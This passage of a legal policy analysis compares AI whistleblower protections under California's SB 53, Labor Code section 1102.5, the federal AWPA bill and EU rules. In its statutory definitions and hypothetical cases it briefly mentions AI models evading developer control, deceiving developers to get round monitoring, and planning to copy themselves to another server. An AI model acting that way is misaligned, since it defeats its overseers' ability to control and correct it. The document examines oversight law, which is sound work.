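One of the ten subjects is how the developer incorporates national and international standards, so a commitment to follow ISO/IEC 42001 can become enforceable under California law. A framework that promises only to "take account of" international standards creates almost no obligation. If a developer writes that it operates the reporting process in control A.3.3 and protects people who use it from reprisals, it must keep that commitment. A reprisal would then expose it to the framework penalty as well as to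 a claim from the employee. Without such a commitment, the penalty would not apply to a reprisal, because SB 53 puts its whistleblower protections in a separate chapter of the state's Labor Code.

That chapter protects certain employees with responsibility for safety risks when they report a breach of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. Other employees in California have to rely on an older, more general law, Labor Code section 1102.5. The section, as published in Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), forbids retaliation against an employee for disclosing information that she has reasonable cause to believe reveals a violation of a state or federal statute. She may disclose it to a government agency, a person with authority over her, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

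Before SB 53, an employee who reported that a company had ignored its own safety policy usually could not cite a violation of law. Now a large developer that ignores its framework violates a state statute, so section 1102.5 covers the report. SB 53 also specifies that its whistleblower chapter does not limit other employees' rights under section 1102.5.

### One broken promise under both rules

In a hypothetical case, a large developer's framework promises to test every frontier model before release for its ability to help with biological weapons. The company falls behind schedule and releases a model without the test. An engineer on the product team, who has no responsibility for safety risks, notices and tells the Attorney General's office. Her manager finds out and fires her.

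The Attorney General can sue the company for breaking its framework. The case is fairly simple, since the company promised a test in the framework and has no results to show. If the company claimed in the report published with the model that the test took place, it may also have broken SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The company pays any penalty to the state, and the engineer receives none of it.

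The engineer has her own claim under section 1102.5. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, so her claim can survive even if a contractor had run the test without her knowledge. She does not have to wait for the Attorney General to sue or win, and a successful suit by the Attorney General would not by itself get her job back.

SB 53 does not require a company with revenue of $500 million or less to publish or follow a framework, so breaking a voluntary one does not in itself violate the statute. But the statute also prohibits smaller frontier developers from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and an employee could report such a statement as a violation. The $1 million penalty applies only to large developers.

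### Whether a vague framework leaves less to report

The large developer's framework could instead have promised only "appropriate evaluations before release". The table compares the two promises, assuming the developer skipped the same test in each case.

| | "We will test for help with biological weapons" | "We will carry out appropriate evaluations" |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney General's case for a penalty | Compare the promise with the test records | Show that the evaluations were inappropriate without this test |
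| Any employee's report of a violation | She can point to a missing test | She needs a reason to think the remaining tests fell short |
| Safety employee's report of a danger | Depends on the danger | Depends on the danger |
| Report of a false statement | Possible if the company claims it ran the test | Possible if the company claims it ran the test |

A vague framework leaves less to report as a violation. It hurts employees outside the safety team most, because they cannot use SB 53's protection for reports of danger and are less likely to know what a proper evaluation involves. A safety tester can still report the danger itself, but only if it comes from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

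SB 53 somewhat limits this vagueness. A framework that omits one of the ten subjects does not comply, and failing to publish a compliant framework carries the same maximum penalty. But a company only has to describe its approach to each subject, and a general description may be enough. The Assembly's floor analysis, *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), states that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures".

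A company can also change its promises, but it must publish a materially modified framework, with a justification, within 30 days of the change. If managers tell an employee that they changed the framework last week but have not yet published the new version, she could find it hard to tell which promises applied on the day of a release and whether a skipped test violated them.

This gives lawyers a reason to remove specific promises from a framework, since each one can lead to a penalty and a protected report. But companies also have reasons to be specific, such as customers who want evidence of safety and the embarrassment of publicly weakening a promise. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make as it implements the law. That choice will affect whistleblowers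 because it determines how much of what they see counts as a violation.

### How SB 53 became narrower

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 53 followed his more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53 Unfinished Business* (2025), SB 1047 would have required shutdown mechanisms and outside audits, and barred the release of models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Newsom agreed that the problem was urgent, but wanted rules that were based on empirical evidence and could adapt as the technology changed. He then convened the experts who produced *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and Wiener based SB 53 on its recommendations.

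The Legislature narrowed SB 53 again on 5 September 2025, a week before the Assembly voted on it. The California Legislature's floor analysis lists thirteen changes, including these:

| Subject | Before the amendments | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors | Whistleblower protection | No protection under SB 53 |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
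| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| False or misleading statements | Prohibited | Allowed if made in good faith and reasonable |
| Certain categories of safety incident | Included some without harm | Only those that result in harm |
| Risk assessments of models used internally | Public disclosure | Confidential summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services |

The Assembly passed the amended bill by 45 votes to 7. The Senate accepted the changes by 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

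*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments to the law that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. Sayidali and colleagues object to the threshold for catastrophic risk and prefer a federal standard, already used for government employees, that covers any "substantial and specific" danger.

The criticism applies most strongly to contractors. SB 53 does not protect an employee outside the safety team who reports a danger, but section 1102.5 still protects that employee when reporting a violation. A contractor generally has neither protection, because section 1102.5 is also written for employees. Outside testers may see a model before most of a developer's own staff do, so excluding them leaves some people who are well placed to notice dangers unprotected.

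The smaller penalty also matters, though less directly for whistleblowers. One million dollars is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. The Attorney General can seek a penalty for each violation, but SB 53 does not define how to count violations. If a company skipped several promised steps, such as tests, before releasing a model, that could count as one violation or several.

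Business groups thought even the amended bill went too far. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet argued in a joint letter, which appears in the California Legislature's analysis, that general whistleblower law already covered AI safety and that a special rule for one industry would cause confusion. They wanted protection to remain tied to illegal acts so that it was clear which reports qualified. They argued that "specific and substantial danger" is a subjective test because researchers often disagree about what is risky. They also called a $1 million penalty excessive for a possible paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations.

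Their point about clarity is reasonable and supports clearly worded frameworks, which make violations easier to recognise. Their claim that existing law was enough is less convincing. The groups cited a California law on unsafe working conditions, but a dangerous model may threaten the public without making the office unsafe. They also said the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects reports of public danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, describe the relevant section of Sarbanes-Oxley as protecting employees of publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud. Neither law would clearly have covered a warning about a dangerous but lawful release.

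There is a better argument for a narrow law. Anthropic supported SB 53 partly because it relied on disclosure and avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous bill. The company argued that without such a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Companies that have to follow their own frameworks have less to gain from quietly cutting back. The earlier veto also suggests that a broader bill might not have become law. These are reasons for a transparency bill, but not for removing contractors' protection, since protecting them would have imposed no technical mandate.

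### New York, Illinois and the United Kingdom

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to SB 53, except that it requires more detailed frameworks and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents instead of SB 53's usual 15 days. The extra detail could give employees clearer violations to report. RAISE does not appear to have a whistleblower chapter like California's, but New York's general whistleblower law provides much of the same protection. Sayidali and colleagues write that state law usually protects only reports of legal violations, and they single out New York as an exception.

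Illinois has also adopted a frontier AI law inspired by SB 53, according to Ziosi. The two laws are similar in what developers publish and how the government checks it, so the Illinois law does not necessarily contain whistleblower clauses. The state's general Whistleblower Act does protect employees, and since January 2025 it has covered good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety as well as reports of illegal conduct.

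The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute. Its general whistleblowing law, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, protects workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing. These include a breach of a legal obligation and a danger to someone's health or safety. A British worker could therefore report a dangerous release without proving that the company had broken a binding promise.

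### The federal bills

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act (AWPA), introduced in May 2025 and still a bill in December 2026, would be the first federal whistleblower law written for AI companies. Senator Chuck Grassley leads the Senate version, S. 1792, and the House version is H.R. 3460. The act would protect people who report AI-related violations of federal law, or some serious dangers even if no law prohibits them. A company could not use a confidentiality agreement to take these rights away.

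AWPA would do little to enforce a framework promise. Gitau and colleagues point out that the only violations it covers are of federal law, so reporting that a developer had broken SB 53 or RAISE would not count as reporting a violation. The employee would have to show that she was also reporting a danger. Even then, the bill refers to a company's "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger, and the company could argue that holding a meeting or ordering a review was an appropriate response. Gitau and colleagues recommend removing those words and adding state AI laws to the list of reportable violations.

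A broken promise might still qualify if it also violated a federal law. For example, if a developer told customers that it had run a test when it had not, an employee could argue that she was reporting deception under the FTC's rules. That argument would be available only where the company had misled someone as well as breached its framework.

In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same protections as an amendment to the defence bill for fiscal 2027. Congress passes a defence bill every year, so this gave the proposal its best chance of becoming law. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. In its announcement, the committee described the text as a product of its own June bill and the version the House passed in July, so the negotiators would probably have had to add an amendment meant for debate on the Senate floor.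 The announcement did not mention AI whistleblowers.

None of the nine division titles in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) refers to AI or whistleblowers, and the sections on procurement and on research and testing include no protection for AI whistleblowers. A provision could still appear elsewhere, such as in the division for "Other Matters", so whether the amendment survived is unconfirmed. Any protection in the negotiated text also still needed final approval before it could take effect.

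Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the much broader draft Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. The 269-page draft would require twice-yearly audits of leading developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It also contains whistleblower protections. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

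### What federal preemption would remove

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Republicans in Congress had already tried in 2025 to block the enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, November 2025). The Great American AI Act would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" (quoted in Law360, *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*).

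This would affect California's rules in different ways:

- **The framework duty.** SB 53's requirement that developers follow their own frameworks looks like a law targeting AI development. SB 53 itself provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it, so the Attorney General would probably lose the power to seek penalties.
- **SB 53's whistleblower chapter.** It applies only to frontier developers, but it regulates how they treat employees. A court could decide either way, and might keep the protection for reports of danger while the protection for reports of SB 53 violations lost its purpose.
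- **Section 1102.5.** This is a general employment law and would probably survive. But an employee could no longer safely assume that a broken framework promise counted as a violation of state law.

The engineer in the earlier example could therefore lose most of her case even if section 1102.5 were never repealed. Her protection depends on the company having a legal duty to keep its promise, and preemption would remove that duty.

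A federal duty could take its place. The draft would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and section 1102.5 covers violations of federal as well as state statutes. If Congress also required developers to follow their published frameworks, the engineer could report the skipped test as a federal violation. If it required only disclosure, she would need to find something false or missing in what the company had published.

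Employees in states with weak whistleblower laws could gain from the draft's own protections, while employees in California could lose some of what they have. Congress could avoid this trade-off by passing whistleblower protection separately, because it can give punished employees a federal claim without suspending state rules on AI development. Even without the draft, SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a frontier developer and a federal body.

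## Whose reports are protected, about what, and how sure they must be

Whether a report is protected depends on what the employee reported, how good her grounds were and her position. The rules vary a lot, even within one state. If two engineers at the same California company sent the Attorney General identical warnings about a dangerous but lawful release, only the one who works on safety would have a claim.

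### Four tests for the subject of a report

The most common test is whether the report is about a violation of law. California's section 1102.5, in the text on the legal website FindLaw, covers violations of local, state and federal regulations as well as statutes. Under this test, the violation can be as minor as a late filing, but a warning that a lawful release could kill people doesn't qualify. Section 1102.5 doesn't require the violation to be the employer's own, which matters for people who test other companies' models.

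Securities law can apply the same test to some safety warnings. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that an employee of a listed AI company might be able to use the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. She would need grounds to think the company was misleading investors about a danger.

A danger test depends on the possible harm, whether or not the conduct is legal. Its usual wording, "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", appears in the Whistleblower Protection Act, a US law for federal employees. In their comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Bullock and Arnold (2025), two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, cite similar provisions, including one for railway workers. They were responding to a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that seemed to protect warnings about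 risky conduct only if the conduct also violated company policy. They argued that this limit would discourage companies from adopting strong safety policies. The final report did not require a policy violation for protection.

Courts have been interpreting "substantial and specific" for federal employees for decades. *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010) concerned a police chief who had warned that understaffing endangered the public. A federal appeals court considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how bad it would be. It is hard to predict how a court would apply these factors to an AI model. If a tester sees a 1-in-200 chance that a release will enable an attack killing 10,000 people, the expected toll is 50 deaths, but a court might still find the danger too remote.

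SB 53 combines a danger test with a much narrower definition. Its protection clause, also on FindLaw, covers a danger to public health or safety only if the danger results from a catastrophic risk. Besides the size threshold (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident), the definition in FindLaw's text of section 1107 limits how the model could contribute:

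- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in much the same form, and risks from lawful federal government activity.

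These limits leave out some very large harms. If a chatbot's medical advice seriously injures 60 people in 60 separate conversations, no single incident reaches the threshold. If criminals use a model to help them shut down a power grid but direct the attack themselves, the item on cyberattacks does not apply, because humans were in control. The list does include a model that gives criminals comparable help with a biological weapon. Meeting the billion-dollar threshold is also not always enough, because the protection clause requires a danger to public health or safety. An employee who foresees a model stealing $2 billion by itself may be describing a catastrophic risk that the clause does not cover.

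*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide from AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, recommends protecting reports of danger to the public however the danger might arise. Ganz and Koch would accept SB 53's size threshold as a fallback, but not its list of pathways to harm. The list is harder to defend than the threshold because its drafters must guess how a new technology will go wrong.

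The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale. Reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society can count as such an impact. The definition sets no numerical thresholds. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to treat four risks as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. When signatories look for other systemic risks, they must also consider a longer list of examples, which includes risks to public mental health and privacy, concentration of power, and child sexual abuse material.

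Each signatory decides for itself which of these further risks its model poses. An employee who reports one of the four named risks can be fairly sure the subject qualifies. If she reports a risk to mental health, the company could answer that it had considered the risk and found it was not systemic. The EU Whistleblowing Directive gives her firmer protection than the Code does, but her report must concern a violation.

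### AWPA's extra condition

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect reports of violations of federal law, serious dangers, and security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. The Institute for Law & AI considers the protection for reports of danger the most important.

That protection depends on the employer's "failure to appropriately respond" to the danger. Gitau and colleagues object that the whistleblower would have to prove both that the danger existed and that the employer responded inadequately. They know of no comparable federal law with this condition, and expect courts would need years to settle what "appropriate" means.

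The burden is somewhat lighter than this suggests. The bill protects information about conduct that the person "reasonably believes" to be an AI violation, and the failure to respond is part of the definition of an AI violation. The whistleblower would therefore need a reasonable belief on both points but wouldn't have to prove either.

A reasonable belief about the response can still be hard to support. A tester knows what her test found, but she may not know whether another team is already working on a fix or whether the board has discussed the result. This is especially a problem for first reports. If she tells her manager about a danger the day she discovers it, the company has not had time to respond, so on a literal reading she has no failure to report. She might gain protection only by waiting for an inadequate response and reporting again. A court could avoid this result by reading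 the bill generously, but the text does not require it to.

Testers look for dangerous capabilities so that the company can deal with them before release, and the drafters may have added the condition to avoid turning every such finding into a whistleblower report. But the protection only matters when a company punishes someone for a finding, and it is hard to see why a company that handled the danger well should be free to do that.

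The bill covers any security lapse that "could potentially allow" theft of the technology, and an employee who reports one would not need to show a public danger or a bad response. The bill would therefore protect a warning that someone could steal a dangerous model more readily than a warning that the company was about to release it.

### How sure the person has to be

Like ISO's definition of a whistleblower, all of these rules can cover a report that turns out to be wrong. Under Ganz and Koch's version of the reasonable belief standard, the test is what a reasonable person with similar expertise would have believed, so expertise can count against the person who reports. For example, a court would expect a biologist who tests models for weapons knowledge to recognise harmless textbook material, but might excuse a software engineer who found it alarming.

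Section 1102.5 and SB 53's protection clause both use "reasonable cause to believe", which means much the same in practice. CalChamber's *whistleblower protections*, guidance for employers from the California Chamber of Commerce, describes a state appeals court ruling that the general whistleblower law protects employees who are mistaken about a violation if their belief was reasonable and in good faith. The guidance also reports a California Supreme Court decision that the law protects employees who report something the employer or a government agency already knows. That helps safety teams, where several people may notice the same problem and the second person to report it would otherwise be unprotected.

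Good faith alone is a lower standard because it requires only an honest belief. SB 53 uses it only for the anonymous internal process that large developers must provide. A covered employee may use that process if she believes in good faith that her information indicates a danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53. The clause that forbids retaliation requires reasonable cause, whether the employee reports to a manager, the Attorney General or a federal authority.

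The anonymous reporting process is open to some people whom SB 53 does not protect for using it. Suppose a new member of a safety team reads a transcript in which a model plans to copy itself to another server, and reports it through this process. She does not realise that the test told the model to play a character who does this, though any of her colleagues would have checked. She is entitled to use the process, and the company owes her monthly updates. But if the company works out who she is and demotes her, a court could find that her belief was honest but unreasonable, and she would have no claim under SB 53.

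The laws also differ in what a person must reasonably believe. The GPAI Code's example on retaliation covers a person with reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true. Section 1102.5 requires reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation, so she also needs a sensible view of the law. An engineer might know that a review did not take place, yet be wrong that the company's framework required one for that model. Her mistake matters little under the Code's wording, as long as the information concerns a systemic risk, but under section 1102.5 she needs good grounds for her reading of the framework.

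Ganz and Koch also want the law to state that a whistleblower's motive is irrelevant, since a tester who dislikes her manager may still have found a real danger. Employers often argue that a whistleblower had mixed motives, such as a grudge, and a good faith standard makes that argument easier because it draws attention to the person's state of mind.

### Who has protection

SB 53's whistleblower chapter protects only a "covered employee", someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. The term covers four kinds of event:

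- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or theft or alteration of them, leads to death, injury or property damage.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

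A tester who looks for weapons capabilities is clearly covered, as is a security engineer who guards the weights. The definition is less clear about an engineer who maintains software a monitoring team relies on. "Responsible" could refer to her job description or to the work she actually does, and a company would prefer the first reading because it controls the job descriptions.

Employees not covered by SB 53 have to rely on Section 1102.5, which is broader in some respects. It protects employees whose employer only suspects that they have reported or are about to, and employees whose relative has reported. SB 53's chapter refers only to retaliation against a covered employee "for disclosing" information.

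Former staff have uncertain protection under SB 53. A developer may not make a contract that prevents a covered employee from making protected reports, so a gag clause signed on her last day should be unlawful. But if she contacts the Attorney General a year later and the company sues her in retaliation, the text does not make clear whether she is still a covered employee. AWPA avoids this problem by expressly covering former employees and former contractors and forbidding discrimination after the job has ended.

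AWPA also protects current independent contractors, whom California's laws mostly leave out. Some agency workers may have a claim under section 1102.5, because its definition of an employer includes certain businesses that use workers supplied by a labour contractor. That definition would not help a self-employed consultant who tests models.

### Outside evaluators

Neither California law nor AWPA deals well with outside evaluators. AWPA defines an employer as whoever pays the person for work. Gitau and colleagues point out that evaluation organisations often test a developer's model under a partnership rather than a paid contract, so the researchers have no employment relationship with the developer. On a plain reading, AWPA would bar the evaluation organisation from firing a researcher for telling a regulator about the developer, but would still let the developer cut off her access, demand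 that her organisation take her off the project or end the partnership.

The EU's rules on testing make this gap more of a problem. The GPAI Code generally requires signatories to have their models tested by independent external evaluators, meaning those with no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory. An evaluator who meets that definition is unlikely to be the developer's employee or contractor under AWPA. The Code's own example on retaliation is more suitable because it can cover outside evaluators.

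Evaluators are also seeing more of what happens inside companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes assessments in which outsiders work in a developer's offices with access similar to an employee's. One METR researcher spent three weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. The chief executives of both developers have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators. These evaluators may learn as much about a safety failure as the developer's own staff, with far less legal protection.

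Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to be able to take serious concerns to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own organisation. They recommend assessment agreements that preserve existing whistleblowing rights, allow exceptions to confidentiality and forbid retaliation. This could work without new legislation, but only if the developer agrees, and a developer has less reason to agree if it has a lot to hide.

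Gitau and colleagues instead propose changing the bill to cover anyone who has access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. The ban on retaliation would then extend to any entity whose contract lets it influence that person's work. They cite several cases in which narrow definitions excluded people who should have been protected. Senators objected that the Labor Department's reading of Sarbanes-Oxley had led it to dismiss more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Congress amended the law in 2010 to cover subsidiaries.

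They also rely on *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), in which the US Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley protects employees of a listed company's contractors. The case supports them less than they suggest, because the workers in *Lawson* complained of retaliation by their own employer, whereas an outside evaluator needs protection from a company that does not employ her. The proposal would therefore go beyond *Lawson*, though the access evaluators now have seems to justify it.

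### Warnings that are part of the job

A safety tester's reports may also be harder to protect because writing them is part of her job. Lawyers call such reports "duty speech". Ganz and Koch warn that an employer may argue that the tester was "merely doing their job" and therefore was not a whistleblower. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about government workers in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), holding that the constitutional right to free speech does not cover statements they make as part of their official duties. The decision does not settle claims under whistleblower statutes, which depend on each statute's wording.

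Section 1102.5 expressly applies "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties". SB 53's whistleblower chapter has no such sentence, although nearly everyone it covers is employed to find and report risks. The better argument is that the chapter still protects reports made as part of the job, because excluding them would leave it with almost nothing to protect. But an employer could argue that the Legislature knew how to protect such reports and chose not to. AWPA does not mention the subject either, and its sponsors could remove the doubt by copying the wording of section 1102.5.

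Even where the law covers reports that employees make as part of their jobs, a routine report may not disclose anything that qualifies for protection. A spreadsheet showing that a model answered 70% of a set of virology questions correctly does not by itself suggest a danger or a violation. It would suggest one if the tester added that the score exceeds the limit in the company's published framework and that the company is going ahead with the release anyway.

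### Four cases

The following table applies the rules to people in different positions. It assumes that the developer is a large company in California that has signed the GPAI Code, and it treats AWPA as if Congress had passed it. For the EU directive, it also assumes that the person's work falls under EU law.

1. **The evaluator** works for a non-profit organisation that tests the developer's model without payment. The developer allows the model one attempt at each task and no software tools, though customers will have both. The model scores low on a biological weapons test, and the developer publishes the score as evidence of safety. She tells an authority that the test understated what the model can do.
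2. **The engineer** works on a product team. The developer's published framework promises that a safety committee will review every new model before release. She sees a release go ahead without the review and reports it.
3. **The researcher** works on the developer's safety team. Test results from successive models lead her to think that within a year a model will be able to evade the monitoring that the company relies on. There has been no incident, and the company has broken no promise.
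4. **The product manager** objects to the launch of a companion chatbot for teenagers. In tests, the chatbot continued sexual conversations with users who said they were 13.

| | Evaluator | Engineer | Researcher | Product manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1102.5 | Protection from her own organisation, if she has reasonable cause to think the published score is misleading | Yes | No, because she has no violation to report | Yes, if she has reasonable cause to suspect a violation |
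| SB 53's whistleblower chapter | No, because she is not the developer's employee | No, because she is not responsible for safety risks | Yes, if the danger is specific enough | No, because of both her job and the subject |
| AWPA | Protection from her own organisation only, if she reports a federal violation or a neglected danger | Only if she also reports a federal violation or a neglected danger | Doubtful, because the company may be responding appropriately | Probably, if the company ignores the test results |
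| GPAI Code's example on retaliation | Probably, if testing counts as work for the developer | Yes, if she tells an authority and the review concerned a systemic risk | Yes, if she tells an authority | Doubtful, because the risk may not be systemic |
| EU directive | Probably | Probably, if the AI Act required the review | Only if the company is neglecting its duty to assess or reduce the risk | Yes, if the launch breaches EU law in a listed field |

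The evaluator has the clearest standard to cite but some of the weakest protection. The Code requires tests to minimise the risk of "under-elicitation", which means failing to bring out everything a model can do, and to at least match the tools and other conditions that the developer expects in real use. In California she has to rely on SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If she worked on the developer's own safety team, both California laws would protect her from the developer.

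As in the earlier example of the skipped weapons test, the engineer's claim under section 1102.5 depends on the promise being in the published framework and not only in an internal policy.

The researcher's case is the hardest to decide. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk must be "foreseeable and material", so she does not have to wait for an incident. But the company's activities must pose a specific danger, and a general belief that advanced AI will escape human control would not be enough. Her report would be stronger if it identified the model and the monitoring system, gave the test results, and explained how a failure could kill or injure more than 50 people. The Code is more favourable to forecasts. Loss of control is one of its four named risks, and a recital on precaution states that signatories should consider extrapolated research and development trends when identifying systemic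 risks.

The product manager can use section 1102.5 largely because lawmakers have already dealt with her subject. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to take reasonable measures against certain sexual content when they know that a user is a minor. Two years earlier, she might have struggled to name a violation. She could have the same trouble today with a harm to children that no legislature has considered, but under AWPA she could report it as a danger to public health or safety.

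In the four cases, SB 53's whistleblower chapter protects only the researcher. California's older, general whistleblower law does more for the other three, even though the evaluator and the engineer report violations of SB 53.

### The case for narrow scope

Employers have some good reasons to want these conditions kept strict. A broad law might protect trivial or mistaken complaints, and an employee who expects to lose her job could raise a safety concern to make herself harder to dismiss. Supporters of broader protection reply that the reasonable belief standard excludes frivolous reports, but it probably excludes fewer of them in AI than in older industries. If half the experts in a field think a capability is dangerous and half do not, either belief is reasonable. The law must then rely mainly on the requirement of a substantial and specific danger to exclude such reports, which is a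 reason to keep that wording.

The same concern does not justify limiting protection to safety staff. A product engineer's report would have to meet the same test as a safety tester's, so excluding product engineers would keep out serious reports as well as trivial ones. Bommasani and colleagues mention a different reason for limiting who is protected. Developers might need additional reporting channels and legal arrangements to cover contractors and other third parties. That burden comes mainly from having to provide a channel, and lawmakers could forbid retaliation against contractors without requiring companies to provide one.

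Trade secrets are a stronger concern, because the details that make a safety report convincing, such as training methods or test results, may also be valuable to competitors. Section 1102.5 does not apply to an employer's actions against employees who violate the confidentiality of trade secrets. This exception could weaken protection at an AI company, where much technical information is secret. SB 53's whistleblower chapter has no such exception. AWPA protects only a "lawful act" of providing information, so an employer could argue that a disclosure was unlawful because it revealed trade secrets.

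The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 partly answers this concern. It gives people immunity from trade secret claims when they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not explicitly cover dangers that break no law, so the researcher in the third case could not safely rely on it. Bommasani and colleagues argue that companies can share sensitive commercial information with the government at little risk if the government handles it securely. Bullock and Arnold suggest a secure government hotline or office for AI reports, partly to reduce the risk of leaks to competitors. These answers work better for reports to authorities than for disclosures to the press.

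The remaining argument for restricting protection is that an agency with few AI specialists could not assess a large number of technical warnings, and serious ones might go unread. Bullock and Arnold expect that, by default, California's government would have no clear chain of command for processing such information. Ganz and Koch recommend that any agency receiving reports have AI expertise or ready access to it. Restricting protection is a poor way to save the agency's time, because it could leave some employees too frightened to send a warning. Officials can instead sort reports by seriousness once they arrive. A broader law would still cost more to run, and none of these proposals estimates how many more reports it would bring in.

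## Where a report may go and what must happen to it

A report can meet every condition for protection and still achieve nothing if nobody deals with it. To handle a report properly, the recipient must acknowledge it, decide how urgent it is and who should deal with it (triage), investigate, escalate it if necessary, give the reporter feedback and keep a record. ISO 37002 gives guidance on these steps, but the laws regulate only some of them.

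### From receipt to closure

The table compares the internal process that SB 53 requires of large developers with the EU Whistleblowing Directive. The text of SB 53 is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, and the directive is on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

| Step | SB 53, internal process | Directive, employer's channel | Directive, national authority |
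|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | No deadline | Within seven days | Within seven days, unless the reporter asks for none or it could expose her |
| Triage | No rule | No rule | Member states may let it put serious cases first and close minor or repetitive ones, with reasons |
| Investigation | No deadline or standard | "Diligent follow-up" by an impartial person or department | Diligent follow-up by trained staff |
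| Escalation | To officers and directors, at least once a quarter | No rule | To another authority, if this one cannot deal with the breach |
| Feedback | Every month | Within three months of acknowledgement | Within three months, or six in justified cases, plus the final outcome |
| Record | No rule | Every report, for no longer than necessary | Every report, for no longer than necessary |

Suppose a tester reports on 1 March that her company has cut a weapons test short, and the company plans to release the model on 15 April. Under SB 53, she should get an update by about 1 April. Under the directive, the company has until 8 March to acknowledge her report. If it acknowledges the report on that day, it has until 8 June to give feedback, almost eight weeks after the planned release. The directive defines feedback as information about action "envisaged or taken" and the reasons for it, so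 the company could meet the deadline by telling her what it intends to do.

Neither law requires the company to postpone the release, or even to find out when it is. A company could easily add a question to its reporting form about whether a release or a large training run is coming up, and send urgent reports straight to someone with the power to delay it.

The directive and SB 53 also have different rules for closing a case. Under the directive, an authority that closes a report as minor or repetitive must tell the reporter and explain why. SB 53 doesn't define when an investigation ends, so the monthly updates presumably stop when the company decides it has finished, which could be after one month.

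The directive's rules on records help in later disputes about what someone reported. When the recipient writes up a report made by phone or in a meeting, the person who made it must have the chance to check, correct and sign the transcript or minutes. SB 53 has no such rule, although an anonymous report made in writing is itself a record.

### SB 53's internal process and the accused officer

SB 53 requires the internal process to be "reasonable" but doesn't define the word. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, warns that people may not use a channel run by the company's lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive who could be the subject of a report. Ganz and Koch recommend three measures that SB 53 doesn't require: putting the board in charge of the process, keeping it independent of executives and the legal team, and ideally letting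 people report directly to the board.

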